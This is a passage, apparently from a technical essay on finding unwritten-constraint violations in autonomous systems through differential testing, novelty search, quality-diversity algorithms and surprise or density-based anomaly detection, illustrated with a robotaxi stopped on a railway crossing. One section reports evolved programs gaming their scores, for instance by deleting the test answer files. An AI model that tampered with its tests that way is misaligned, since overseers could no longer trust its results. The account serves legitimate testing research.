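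Lee and colleagues searched for near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They started from 2,700 two-aircraft situations drawn from a statistical model of real radar data, and kept the ten best results from each. Of those 27,000 results, 28 contained a near-collision, and these came from only ten starting situations. The reverse search, for near-collisions that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X, found 39 from 22 starting situations. These counts don't measure how much safer ACAS X is, because the search targeted rare failures and some results shared a starting situation. Separate evidence on overall risk comes from large sets of simulated encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

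In one of the 28 cases, two aircraft were moving towards each other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before they could. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In other cases, one aircraft was turning while climbing or descending very fast, or both were turning towards each other.

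Lee and colleagues judged the encounters themselves, concluded that all 28 would be rare in practice, and reported their findings to the developers. They also noted that ACAS X tends to give its advice later than TCAS, which helps it avoid needless alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The comparison revealed this drawback, but the designers still had to decide whether fewer distractions for pilots justified it.

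This experiment compared the two systems but also used a written definition of failure. If ACAS X had given confusing advice without causing a near-collision, the search would not have counted it as a failure. A purely differential test would flag any disagreement between the systems, including harmless ones, so people would have many more cases to examine.

Neither kind of comparison can flag a fault that both systems share and that produces the same result in each. The same paper describes a good candidate for such a fault. In separate tests of ACAS X alone, with three aircraft in each encounter, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 starting situations. In some of them, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two about who should climb and who should descend. All three were then instructed to hold the same vertical speed, so they flew towards each other without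 gaining vertical separation. This happens because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The developers already knew of the problem, and the teams behind both systems were working on it. If both systems failed in such an encounter, the differential search would not have favoured it.

The two simulations also used the same model of the world, with noise-free sensors and pilots who obeyed perfectly, five seconds after the initial instruction and usually three seconds after any later one. Neither simulation could show what would happen if real pilots distrusted some advice and ignored it.

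The robotaxi company could compare this month's software with last month's. If the old version waited before the railway crossing and the new one stopped on it, the comparison would flag the stop, even though nobody had written a rule about crossings. It would also flag the opposite change, so a person would have to decide which version was right. If both versions stopped on the rails, the comparison would not reveal the fault. Another company's taxi is less likely to share the fault, but it would also choose different speeds, gaps and stopping places on nearly every run, so the stop on the rails would be one difference among thousands.

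## Novelty search and the choice of what to compare

A company with only one version of its taxi can still look for differences by using novelty search, which compares each run with all the runs before it. The search rewards a run for being unlike earlier ones and ignores whether the run succeeded or failed, so it might reach violations that no written requirement would lead to.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and robots on computers, describes how Kenneth Stanley got the idea of searching without a goal. He was using a website where people breed pictures, and had started from an image that looked like an alien's face, when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now resembled wheels. Soon afterwards he had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make.

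### Rewarding difference

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm breeds better networks. The usual method scores each network by how close its robot finishes to the goal. If the maze has dead ends near the goal, this score can trap the search in them, because a robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it.

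Novelty search uses a different score:

1. It reduces each run to a short list of numbers, the behaviour descriptor. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the robot's final position.
2. It finds the $k$ most similar descriptors among the current population and an archive of earlier runs.
3. It averages the distances to them. For a run with descriptor $x$ and nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$, the novelty is

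$$N(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, it adds the run to the archive.
5. It breeds from the networks with the highest novelty and repeats the process.

The archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviour it has already found. To test a robotaxi this way, the company would evolve test inputs instead of networks, and the descriptor would summarise the taxi's trace.

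In 39 of 40 attempts, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal of a hard maze. Searching with the usual score succeeded in three of 40, and choosing parents at random succeeded in four. This is strong evidence that a sensible-looking score can keep a search away from the behaviour it is meant to find, and that rewarding behaviour for being different can avoid this.

But the advantage depended on the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could wander into the empty space outside, where almost every stopping place was new. Novelty search then succeeded in only five of 100 attempts, and search guided by the usual score succeeded in two. The same problem could arise in a simulated town if the search can vary everything in it, because traffic can differ in countless harmless ways.

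Novelty search also did not detect when it had solved the maze. The researchers used a separate check, which counted a robot as successful if it finished within five units of the goal. Without this check, the successful robot would have been one more entry in the archive. A search for unwritten constraints has no equivalent check.

### A novelty score by hand

Suppose the robotaxi company describes each run by two numbers, the taxi's mean speed in metres per second and its smallest gap in metres. In the run that ends on the railway crossing, these are 4.0 and 3.0. The archive holds three earlier runs.

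| Earlier run | Mean speed | Smallest gap | Distance from the stop on the rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue at a red light | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Queue behind a bus | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Queue at roadworks | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

With $k = 3$, the novelty of the stop on the rails is (0.5 + 1.3 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.93. An uneventful drive down an empty street, with a mean speed of 13 and a smallest gap of 15, has a novelty of about 14.7 against the same archive. If the threshold is 2, the algorithm archives the empty-street drive and discards the stop on the rails, because the stop's mean speed and smallest gap are similar to those of any other queue.

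The company could add a third number, the seconds the taxi stands on the rails. This is 25 for the new run and zero for the others, so its novelty rises to about 25. But, as with hand-written guidance, someone must first think that standing on the rails might matter.

The units matter too. If the company measures the time on the rails in minutes, the novelty is only about 1.03, and the algorithm drops the run again. Rescaling the features to have similar spreads would prevent this, but it would also mean deciding how much each feature should count.

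A more general descriptor could include the map coordinates where the taxi stopped. The first stop on the crossing would then count as new even if nobody had thought of railways, and so would the first stop outside a bakery. The search would be more likely to reach and flag the violation, but the violation would be hard to find among all the harmless stops in new places.

Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptors on the hard maze with its walls in place. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives 400 numbers, did not make the search significantly slower. They suggest this is partly because their algorithm starts with simple networks and gradually adds to them, so it tends to find simple behaviour first. A search over test inputs for a taxi has no such ordering, so the result may not apply there.

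Making the descriptor much coarser did slow the search, which needed about three times as many evaluations when the descriptor recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid the robot ended in. The search did far worse when the descriptor was the distance to the goal, succeeding in 11 of 40 attempts, because places on opposite sides of the maze can be equally far from the goal. The robotaxi company would make the same mistake if it used robustness as the descriptor, because the stop on the rails and any run whose smallest gap is 3 metres both score +2.

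A behaviour's novelty score also falls as the behaviour is repeated, because each archived copy becomes a near neighbour of the next. With time on the rails measured in seconds, the first stop there scores about 25, a second, identical stop about 17, a third about 8 and a fourth zero. This spares the reviewer from hundreds of copies, but it also means that a fault the taxi often repeats soon stops scoring as novel, and a reviewer who misses the first three examples will not see a fourth in the archive.

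### Keeping the best run of each kind

MAP-Elites, a related algorithm, divides the space of descriptors into cells and keeps one run in each. It changes a stored run slightly, tries the result and determines which cell the new run belongs in. As *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, the new run is stored if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the run already there. This produces a collection of different runs, each the best found so far in its cell.

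For a tester, "best" can mean closest to failure. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses quality-diversity algorithms to evolve terrains on which walking robots fail in many different ways.

MAP-Elites could discard the robotaxi run that the company needs. Suppose one cell covers mean speeds from 3 to 6 and smallest gaps from 2 to 4. The stop on the rails enters this cell with a robustness of +2. The queue at the red light belongs in the same cell, and its robustness of +1.5 is closer to failure, so MAP-Elites keeps the queue and discards the stop on the rails.

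Users normally choose the descriptors, and *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes these users as experts. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) treats the choice of success test, score and descriptor as the main difficulty in designing such a search. Its method samples many possible scores and descriptors to avoid relying on an expert. A robotaxi company that sampled enough descriptors might find one that separates the crossing from other places, but only if the simulator records something that differs between them.

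### Diversity in tests of driving software

*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) applies the idea to Apollo, the driving software that Sun and colleagues tested against traffic laws. The tool varies the routes, positions and speeds of other vehicles, and compares runs by how Apollo's car moves.

The tool samples the car's motion, such as its speed and heading, ten times a second. For each one-second window, it computes eight statistics per quantity, including the mean, minimum, maximum and variance. A clustering algorithm then sorts the windows into ten groups, so a run becomes a sequence of group labels. To calculate the distance between two runs, the tool counts the positions where their labels differ, adds the difference in length, and divides the total by the length of the longer run. For example, 3-3-3-7-7 and 3-3-5-7-7-9 differ at one position and by one in length, so their distance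 is 2/6, or about 0.33. The tool treats a run as new behaviour if its distance from every stored run exceeds 0.4.

Cheng and colleagues did not abandon objectives altogether. The tool keeps a passing run if it shows new behaviour or comes closer to a violation than the run it grew out of. It also gives each stored run an "energy", which rises when variations of that run fail or come closer to failing, and it varies high-energy runs more often. Three written checks decide what counts as a failure:

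- the car must not collide with another vehicle;
- it must not touch a line it may not cross, such as a double yellow line or the kerb;
- it must finish within 1 metre of its destination.

The researchers compared BehAVExplor with random testing, AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA, which uses fast approximations of the simulator. Each tool had five 12-hour runs on each of four driving tasks. BehAVExplor found 16 distinct kinds of violation, AV-Fuzzer found 12, random testing found 10 and SAMOTA found 8. The researchers sorted the failures into kinds by hand, so these counts depend on their judgement.

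Comparing BehAVExplor with a version that doesn't compare behaviour gives a cleaner test of what diversity adds. Averaged over the four tasks, the reduced version found about 70 violations per run but only 4.5 distinct kinds, while the full tool found about 63 violations and 7.2 kinds. Rewarding different behaviour therefore led to slightly fewer violations but more variety among them.

All 16 kinds broke one of the three written rules. In one, the car overtook on the side for oncoming traffic although the next lane in its own direction was empty. The tool flagged this because the car touched an illegal line, and the researchers recognised what was odd about it. If the line had been a broken one that cars may cross, the same manoeuvre could have passed all three checks.

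BehAVExplor also returns the passing runs it kept, and some of these could well violate an unwritten constraint. The published evaluation counts and classifies only the failures, so it does not show whether any did.

### What a newer descriptor adds

Two runs can involve the same movements but very different dangers. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing into an empty lane and changing into an occupied one. A descriptor based only on the car's own motion would not distinguish between them.

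Their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, therefore describes the surroundings as well. It divides the area within 50 metres of the car into 32 zones and records which contain another vehicle. It also records collisions and whether the car is accelerating, braking, turning left or right, or holding its course. For each run, it uses these records to estimate a graph of causes and effects, such as "vehicle close behind on the right, plus acceleration, leads to a collision". It looks for runs whose graphs differ from those of earlier runs.

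Tang and colleagues tested it on a later version of Apollo, with two ten-hour runs per tool on each of four tasks. The averages were as follows.

| Tool | Violations | Distinct combinations of surroundings, action and violation |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 |

DoppelTest, which puts several cars with the same driving software on the road together, found nearly six times as many violations as random testing but no more distinct combinations. A high count of failures is therefore poor evidence of variety. The paper reports that Causal-Fuzzer increased variety by 134% over DoppelTest, but the increase over AV-Fuzzer, the next-best tool on this measure, is about 90%. The measure also favours Causal-Fuzzer, because it counts differences in the same graphs that the tool uses to guide its search.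 The experiment did not include BehAVExplor, so it cannot show that Causal-Fuzzer's newer descriptor is better than BehAVExplor's.

Causal-Fuzzer checks only for collisions and for reaching the destination. Its 32 zones contain either vehicles or nothing, so the robotaxi on the rails would again look like a car in a queue, although the tool now records much more about the queue.

Some violations are visible only when several cars are considered together. *Drivora* (2026) presents a platform that can run several cars with the same software at once, and in one demonstration, three cars block one another permanently. Testing a single car could not produce this deadlock, much as a trace of one Waymo taxi could not show the backlog during the power cut. The paper leaves systematic comparisons for future work.

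Companies may also find these searches hard to run. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners saw promise in AutoFuzz, another tool that looks for varied traffic violations. But many of their test scenarios were recordings of real drives that they could not freely alter, so a search had little to vary.

### Who noticed the odd solutions

Many of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected describe searches that broke rules nobody had written down. Most of these searches optimised an ordinary score, so they are evidence about optimisation in general more than about novelty search.

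GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In some experiments, a candidate's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores. The researchers didn't believe the scores, so they inspected the candidates by hand and found that they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring function gave full marks to every candidate. The deletion violated an unwritten rule that a repair must not interfere with the test.

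Robert Feldt became suspicious for a similar reason in 1997, while evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Some candidates applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, so they received the top score for a gentle stop. The score already included the relevant rule, since it penalised stress on the aircraft and the pilot. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the fault was in the simulator's domain knowledge. The experience contributed to proposals for using evolution to test software and to refine engineers' knowledge of their requirements.

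In a third case, Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues were trying to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from geology as the score. The search returned layouts with very high scores, and the team was delighted rather than suspicious. Then an expert looked at the layouts, which showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and said they could not be considered a solution "by anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data". This comes close to the full sequence of reaching, flagging and recognising, though the experimenters needed an expert because the rule was tacit knowledge they lacked.

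Antoine Cully and his colleagues used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could carry on after losing a leg. Their descriptor for each gait was six numbers, the share of time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without using its feet, so they expected the cell with six zeros to stay empty. The algorithm filled that cell, and the video showed the robot lying on its back and walking on its elbows.

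The elbow walk broke an expectation but no constraint that anyone held, so novelty alone would be a poor reason to call it a failure. The researchers noticed it because the descriptor put it in its own cell and they had firm beliefs about that cell. If they had described gaits by speed and direction, the elbow walk might have shared a cell with an ordinary slow walk, and a slightly faster gait could have replaced it before anyone watched the video.

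### The stories that nobody could send in

The collection's organisers wrote to researchers' mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Researchers could submit only the oddities they had noticed. If the expert had not looked at Schoenauer's rock layouts, the team might have reported them as a success, and the story would not have been in the collection.

The anecdotes therefore show that searches can reach violations of unwritten rules and that people sometimes recognise them. They can't be used to estimate how often either happens, because nobody knows how many violations went unnoticed or how many searches produced nothing strange. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. This would help estimate how many searches produced nothing strange, but not how many violations went unnoticed, because researchers can report only what they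 noticed.

Two of the stories show how easily a person can dismiss an important result, although these results were findings about biology, not broken norms. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying simulated organisms that kept producing a substance that was a burden to make when most others had stopped. He found that the genes responsible overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, and he thought this was probably an uninteresting artefact until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that real genomes contain overlapping genes too. Carole Knibbe had noticed that the size of her simulated genomes, including the parts that coded for nothing, varied with their mutation rate. She considered this trivial, and said so when she happened to meet the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor. Duret called the result for the non-coding parts a scoop. Theory had led researchers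 to expect the relation only for the coding parts, and it turned out that no model had predicted it for the rest.

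## Why surprise needs a model of normal behaviour

Knibbe found the result trivial and Duret considered it a scoop because they had different expectations. A test method that looks for surprising traces also needs expectations, which somebody has to choose. Novelty search only measures how far a run is from earlier runs, whereas methods based on surprise use a reference model of normal behaviour that gives each observation a probability.

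### Surprisal in the robotaxi's logs

The simplest measure is surprisal, also known as Shannon surprise after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. If the reference model gives an observation $y$ the probability $P(y)$, its surprisal in bits is

$$-\log_2 P(y)$$

A certain event scores 0 bits and a coin landing heads scores 1. Each further halving of the probability adds one more bit.

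Suppose the robotaxi company uses the taxi's own logs as the reference. When traffic queues across the railway crossing, the taxi stops on it 1 time in 8. It passes a horse-drawn carriage in 1 of 4,096 trips, always slowly and with plenty of room. The company can also use recordings of human drivers, who meet carriages just as rarely but stop on the crossing in a queue only 1 time in 1,024.

| Event | Reference: the taxi's logs | Reference: human drivers |
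|---|---|---|
| Stopping on the crossing | 1 in 8, 3 bits | 1 in 1,024, 10 bits |
| Passing a carriage | 1 in 4,096, 12 bits | 1 in 4,096, 12 bits |

If the company measures surprise from the taxi's logs and reviews everything above 8 bits, it will review the carriage and miss the stop on the rails. It misses the stop, which is a real fault, because the taxi stops on the crossing so often that the logs show this as normal. Reviewing the carriage is a separate error, since the event was rare but nothing went wrong.

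Using human drivers as the reference corrects the first error, because the stop now scores 10 bits and reaches the reviewer. The second error remains, because the harmless carriage still scores 12 bits and is listed above the stop.

That ranking also depends on what the company counts. The crossing figures are per queue, while the carriage figures are per trip. If a queue reaches across the railway on 1 trip in 16, human drivers stop on the crossing on 1 trip in 16,384. Counted per trip, the stop scores 14 bits and ranks above the carriage.

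The company could instead score only what the taxi did given the circumstances, since the taxi didn't cause the carriage to be there. The surprisal becomes $-\log_2 P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ describes the circumstances. If nearly every driver who meets a carriage slows down and leaves room, doing so scores close to zero. This would remove much of the second error if the recordings contain enough encounters with carriages to estimate this probability.

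But somebody has to choose what goes into $x$. If $x$ records that the taxi has already driven onto the crossing behind a stationary van, stopping is almost certain, so the stop on the rails also scores close to zero, even with human drivers as the reference.

### Bayesian surprise

*Human Perception of Surprise* is a user study that criticises surprisal for treating "unlikely" events as if they were "unexpected" ones. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) contrasts it with Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation changes an observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it over a set of hypotheses, or models, $M$. The observer starts with a probability $P(M)$ for each and updates it to $P(M \mid D)$ after seeing the data $D$. For a finite set of hypotheses, the surprise is

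$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis.

Suppose an engineer thinks the taxi is equally likely to be careful or careless at crossings. If careful, it stops on them in 1 of 1,024 queues, and if careless, in 1 of 8. A stop is therefore 128 times as probable if the taxi is careless, so after seeing one, she should put the probability of carelessness at 128/129, or about 99%. The surprise is about 0.93 wows. A second stop hardly changes her beliefs, and its surprise is about 0.01 wows.

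The carriage scores exactly zero because it is equally improbable under both hypotheses and so gives her no reason to change her mind. Itti and Baldi make the same point about outliers in general. They also note that a screen of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising, although each pattern is extremely improbable.

Bayesian surprise therefore handles the carriage better than surprisal does, but its scores depend on the engineer's hypotheses. If her two hypotheses were about how the taxi treats cyclists, and both gave a stop on the rails the same probability, that stop would score zero too. It scores high here because she had already wondered about crossings. The habitual wrong behaviour also becomes unsurprising much sooner than it does under surprisal, after a single example.

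Itti and Baldi tested their measure by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched video clips. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise, rising to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip chose. The beliefs in this experiment concerned simple features such as colour and motion. These results are good evidence that surprise predicts where people look, which could help with flagging, but people also look at many things they don't object to.

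### Surprise adequacy for neural networks

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) adapted the idea to software that contains a neural network. Their reference is the network's training data. They run the network on each training example $x_i$ and record how strongly its artificial neurons respond as a list of numbers $\alpha(x_i)$. A new input is surprising if its list is unusual compared with those from the training data.

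They offer two ways of measuring this. The likelihood-based version places a small bell curve $K$ around each of the $n$ training examples' lists and averages the curves to estimate a density:

$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big)\right)$$

The distance-based version is for networks that sort inputs into classes:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\text{dist}_a}{\text{dist}_b}$$

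Here $\text{dist}_a$ is the distance from the new input to the nearest training example in the class the network assigned to it, and $\text{dist}_b$ is the distance from that example to the nearest one in another class. If these are 3 and 2, the score is 1.5. This version doesn't suit a network that outputs a steering angle, because steering angles have no classes.

Kim and colleagues found that networks that recognise handwritten digits and photographs of objects made more mistakes on more surprising images. The surprise score can therefore help testers choose inputs that are likely to cause mistakes, but the score alone cannot show that an output is wrong. The researchers measured mistakes using images with known labels. They also warn that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals.

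Neural networks process inputs in layers, and the reference depends on which layer the tester records as well as on the training data. One experiment used likelihood-based surprise to detect images of digits that an attack had subtly altered to fool the network. Detection was scored on a scale where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is guessing. With the same network, images and training data, the score was 99.48% using an early layer and 37.96% using the last hidden layer. The second score was so low because many altered images were less surprising in that layer than ordinary ones.

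### No trace is surprising in itself

These measures differ, but all of them need something besides the trace. The general argument has three steps:

1. A surprise score compares an observation with an expectation, or measures how much the observation changes one.
2. Different references can hold different expectations about the same trace, and the trace doesn't determine which reference to use.
3. So a trace has no surprise score until somebody supplies a reference.

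*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) provides good support for the idea that surprise depends on prior expectations. It examines 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from research on the brain. In its framework, every definition is a function of the observation, the circumstances and what the observer believed beforehand. Some use the probability of the observation, as surprisal does. Others use the distance between the observation and a single best guess, or use the whole distribution of beliefs.

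A trace's surprisal depends on the probability distribution used to calculate it. For any trace and any positive number of bits, some distribution gives the trace exactly that surprisal. One distribution might give the stop on the rails a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit of surprisal, and another might give it 1/1,024, or 10 bits. Neither distribution is in the trace, which contains only positions, speeds and times.

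#### Compression

One possible objection is that compression avoids the need for a reference. A computer can shrink a log file with a standard program such as gzip and treat traces that don't shrink much as surprising, without anyone collecting examples of normal driving.

But a compressor contains assumptions about which patterns are common. Consider a code that gives each trace its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If $L(\tau)$ is the number of bits for trace $\tau$, Kraft's inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that

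$$\sum_\tau 2^{-L(\tau)} \leq 1$$

The numbers $2^{-L(\tau)}$ can therefore serve as probabilities, though they may sum to less than 1. If a trace takes 10 bits, the code in effect gives it a probability of 1/1,024. The compressed length of a trace is its surprisal under the distribution that the code implies.

General-purpose compressors give short codes to repetitive data. When a taxi stops on the rails for 25 seconds, its trace repeats the same position, so it compresses very well and looks unsurprising. A compressor designed around human driving could give the same stop a longer code.

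A more abstract version of the objection uses the length of the shortest computer program that would print the trace. This removes the choice of compressor but requires a choice of programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very long traces but can easily outweigh the differences between short ones. A short program is also a sign that the trace is regular, but a trace can be regular even when the taxi repeatedly breaks a rule.

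#### Prediction error

Another objection is that a program can predict the next moment of a trace and measure its error without calculating any probabilities. The expectation is then in the predictor. If it predicts $\hat{y}$ and its errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the surprisal of the actual value $y$, measured with natural logarithms, is

$$-\ln p(y) = \frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

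so ranking observations by squared error is the same as ranking them by surprisal under that model. Even the crudest predictor, which assumes that the next moment will be like the present one, is a reference. It predicts a motionless taxi perfectly, wherever the taxi has stopped.

Practitioners often say openly that they rely on a model of normal behaviour. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022), a survey of methods for driving, describes some systems that try to reconstruct "normality" and treat any deviation as anomalous. Others predict the camera images that should come next if conditions are normal.

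### Density depends on the coordinates

Even if a company collected enough data to model normal driving perfectly, it would still have a choice to make for measurements that vary continuously, such as speed. The probability of any exact value is zero, so the model uses probability density, which is the probability per unit of whatever the company chooses to measure.

Suppose the taxi's average speed on a certain street is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 20 metres per second. The density is 1/15 at every speed, so no speed is more anomalous than another. Now suppose the company records pace instead, in seconds per metre. Pace is $1/v$ for a speed $v$, and its density works out as

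$$\frac{v^2}{15}$$

Measured by pace, the density is about 26.7 at 20 metres per second and about 1.7 at 5. The fast drives now have 16 times the density of the slow ones, which makes the slow ones 4 bits more surprising. The drives and the information about them are the same, but converting to pace squeezes the fast drives together and spreads the slow ones apart.

For any invertible change of coordinates $f$, the rule is

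$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

where the last factor corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this rule to prove two results. If two descriptions of an event carry the same information, they argue, an ideal detector should reach the same verdict on both. Methods based on density don't.

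They first show that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can make the density at every point equal almost any chosen positive score. The change stretches or squeezes one coordinate at each point by the ratio of the old density to the desired score. Points that looked normal can therefore look anomalous, and vice versa.

The second result applies to data with at least two dimensions. For any normal point and any anomalous one, there is a change of coordinates that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing the perfect density, and knowing that it has a familiar shape such as a bell curve, therefore isn't enough to tell which individual events are anomalous.

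Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels at once. But the white pixels all have nearly the same colour, so they are packed into a tiny region of colour space and their density equals that of the black ones. The density method flags only the dark grey, which the eye can hardly distinguish from black. (The formula as printed makes white pixels far too rare for the densities to match. They match if white has a share of about 1 in 1,001.)

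The robotaxi's figures, such as 1 in 8 queues, are probabilities of whole categories of events, so measuring pace instead of speed would not change them. But they do depend on how the categories are defined, as Le Lan and Dinh point out about discrete data generally. "Stopped in a queue" happens on most days and scores very little. "Stopped with the front axle 1.37 metres past the first rail" might score 20 bits, but so would an equally precise description of a stop outside the bakery. The score is useful to the company only if the category is about as broad as "stopped on the crossing".

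These proofs show what can go wrong, but sensible choices of coordinates often give similar rankings. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), a study of particle collisions, scored each event both in the physical measurements and in the coordinates its model uses internally. The two rankings correlated above 0.99. One reason to still prefer the physical measurements, according to the study, is that physicists interpret deviations in those terms.

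#### Dividing one density by another

Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the hidden choice explicit by dividing the density under one distribution by the density under another. A change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The user must supply the second distribution, which amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like.

The robotaxi company already has two distributions. It can divide how often the taxi does something by how often human drivers do it. For the stop on the crossing, the ratio is

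$$\frac{1/8}{1/1{,}024} = 128$$

or 7 bits. For the carriage it is 1, or 0 bits. On these two events, the ratio corrects both errors, because it looks for behaviour that is more common in the taxi than in people instead of behaviour that is rare.

Comparing the taxi with human drivers would also flag every harmless difference, such as always signalling or leaving cyclists more room. If the taxi copied a bad human habit at the usual human rate, the ratio of the two rates would be 1 and the comparison would not flag the habit.

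### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

The problem of coordinates is theoretical, but researchers had already met a similar one in practice. Many had expected a neural network trained to model the density of its data to give unfamiliar data a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this on a network called Glow in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks, and then showed it SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

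They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers were on average about 3,300 bits less surprising than the CIFAR-10 photographs, the kind of image the network was trained on. Two other types of model had the same problem. It did not occur when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

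*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why such models never generate house numbers even though they give them a high likelihood. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough.

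Kamkari and colleagues give an example with two clusters of points in three dimensions. A flat disc holds 99.9% of the probability, with a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. A needle holds the other 0.1%, with a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. The density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that at the centre of the disc, yet only one sample in 1,000 comes from the needle. Simple images resemble the needle because they vary in fewer ways than complicated ones. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the model's data vary in enough directions around it. With this extra check, they matched or beat the best methods that used the same kinds of model.

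This may matter for the robotaxi, although these experiments used images. A stationary taxi produces a simple trace, with zero speed and a constant position. A density model trained on busy city driving could plausibly give that trace a high likelihood, for the same reason that Glow gave high likelihoods to images of house numbers.

Later work has not restored confidence in likelihood as a general detector. *Resultant* (2024) says the fundamental reasons for the failure are still unresolved. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) again lists likelihood as unreliable, and cites the argument that likelihood depends mostly on low-level features that different image collections share.

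A better model of the normal data can be a worse detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained models detected unfamiliar data as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. Stopping early does not fully solve the problem, since Nalisnick and colleagues saw it throughout training. In one experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), detection improved steadily as the researchers made a simple density model less accurate. They argue that estimating how probable an input is under the training data is a different task from estimating whether it came from somewhere else.

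One current approach is to model density in a space other than pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the internal representation of an image classifier. They prove that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar data are spread uniformly. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that this assumption depends on the coordinates, because data spread evenly over pixels will generally not be spread evenly over a network's representation. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines several networks' representations because a method based on one network depends on what that network represents.

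Plain likelihood is still used. *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey, presents $-\log p(x)$ as a standard anomaly score, on the assumption that anomalies lie where density is low. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that covers particle physics, describes the same approach but warns that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good detection.

### Choosing a reference

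The robotaxi company could use at least five references for normal behaviour. The table shows how each would treat the stop on the rails and what harmless behaviour it might flag.

| Reference | Stop on the rails | Harmless behaviour it might flag |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi's own past | Unsurprising, because it is a habit | A new route |
| Human drivers | Surprising | Keeping strictly to the speed limit |
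| A physical model | Unsurprising, because the brakes worked normally | Rolling slightly further on a wet road |
| An earlier version of the software | Surprising only if that version waited | An improvement |
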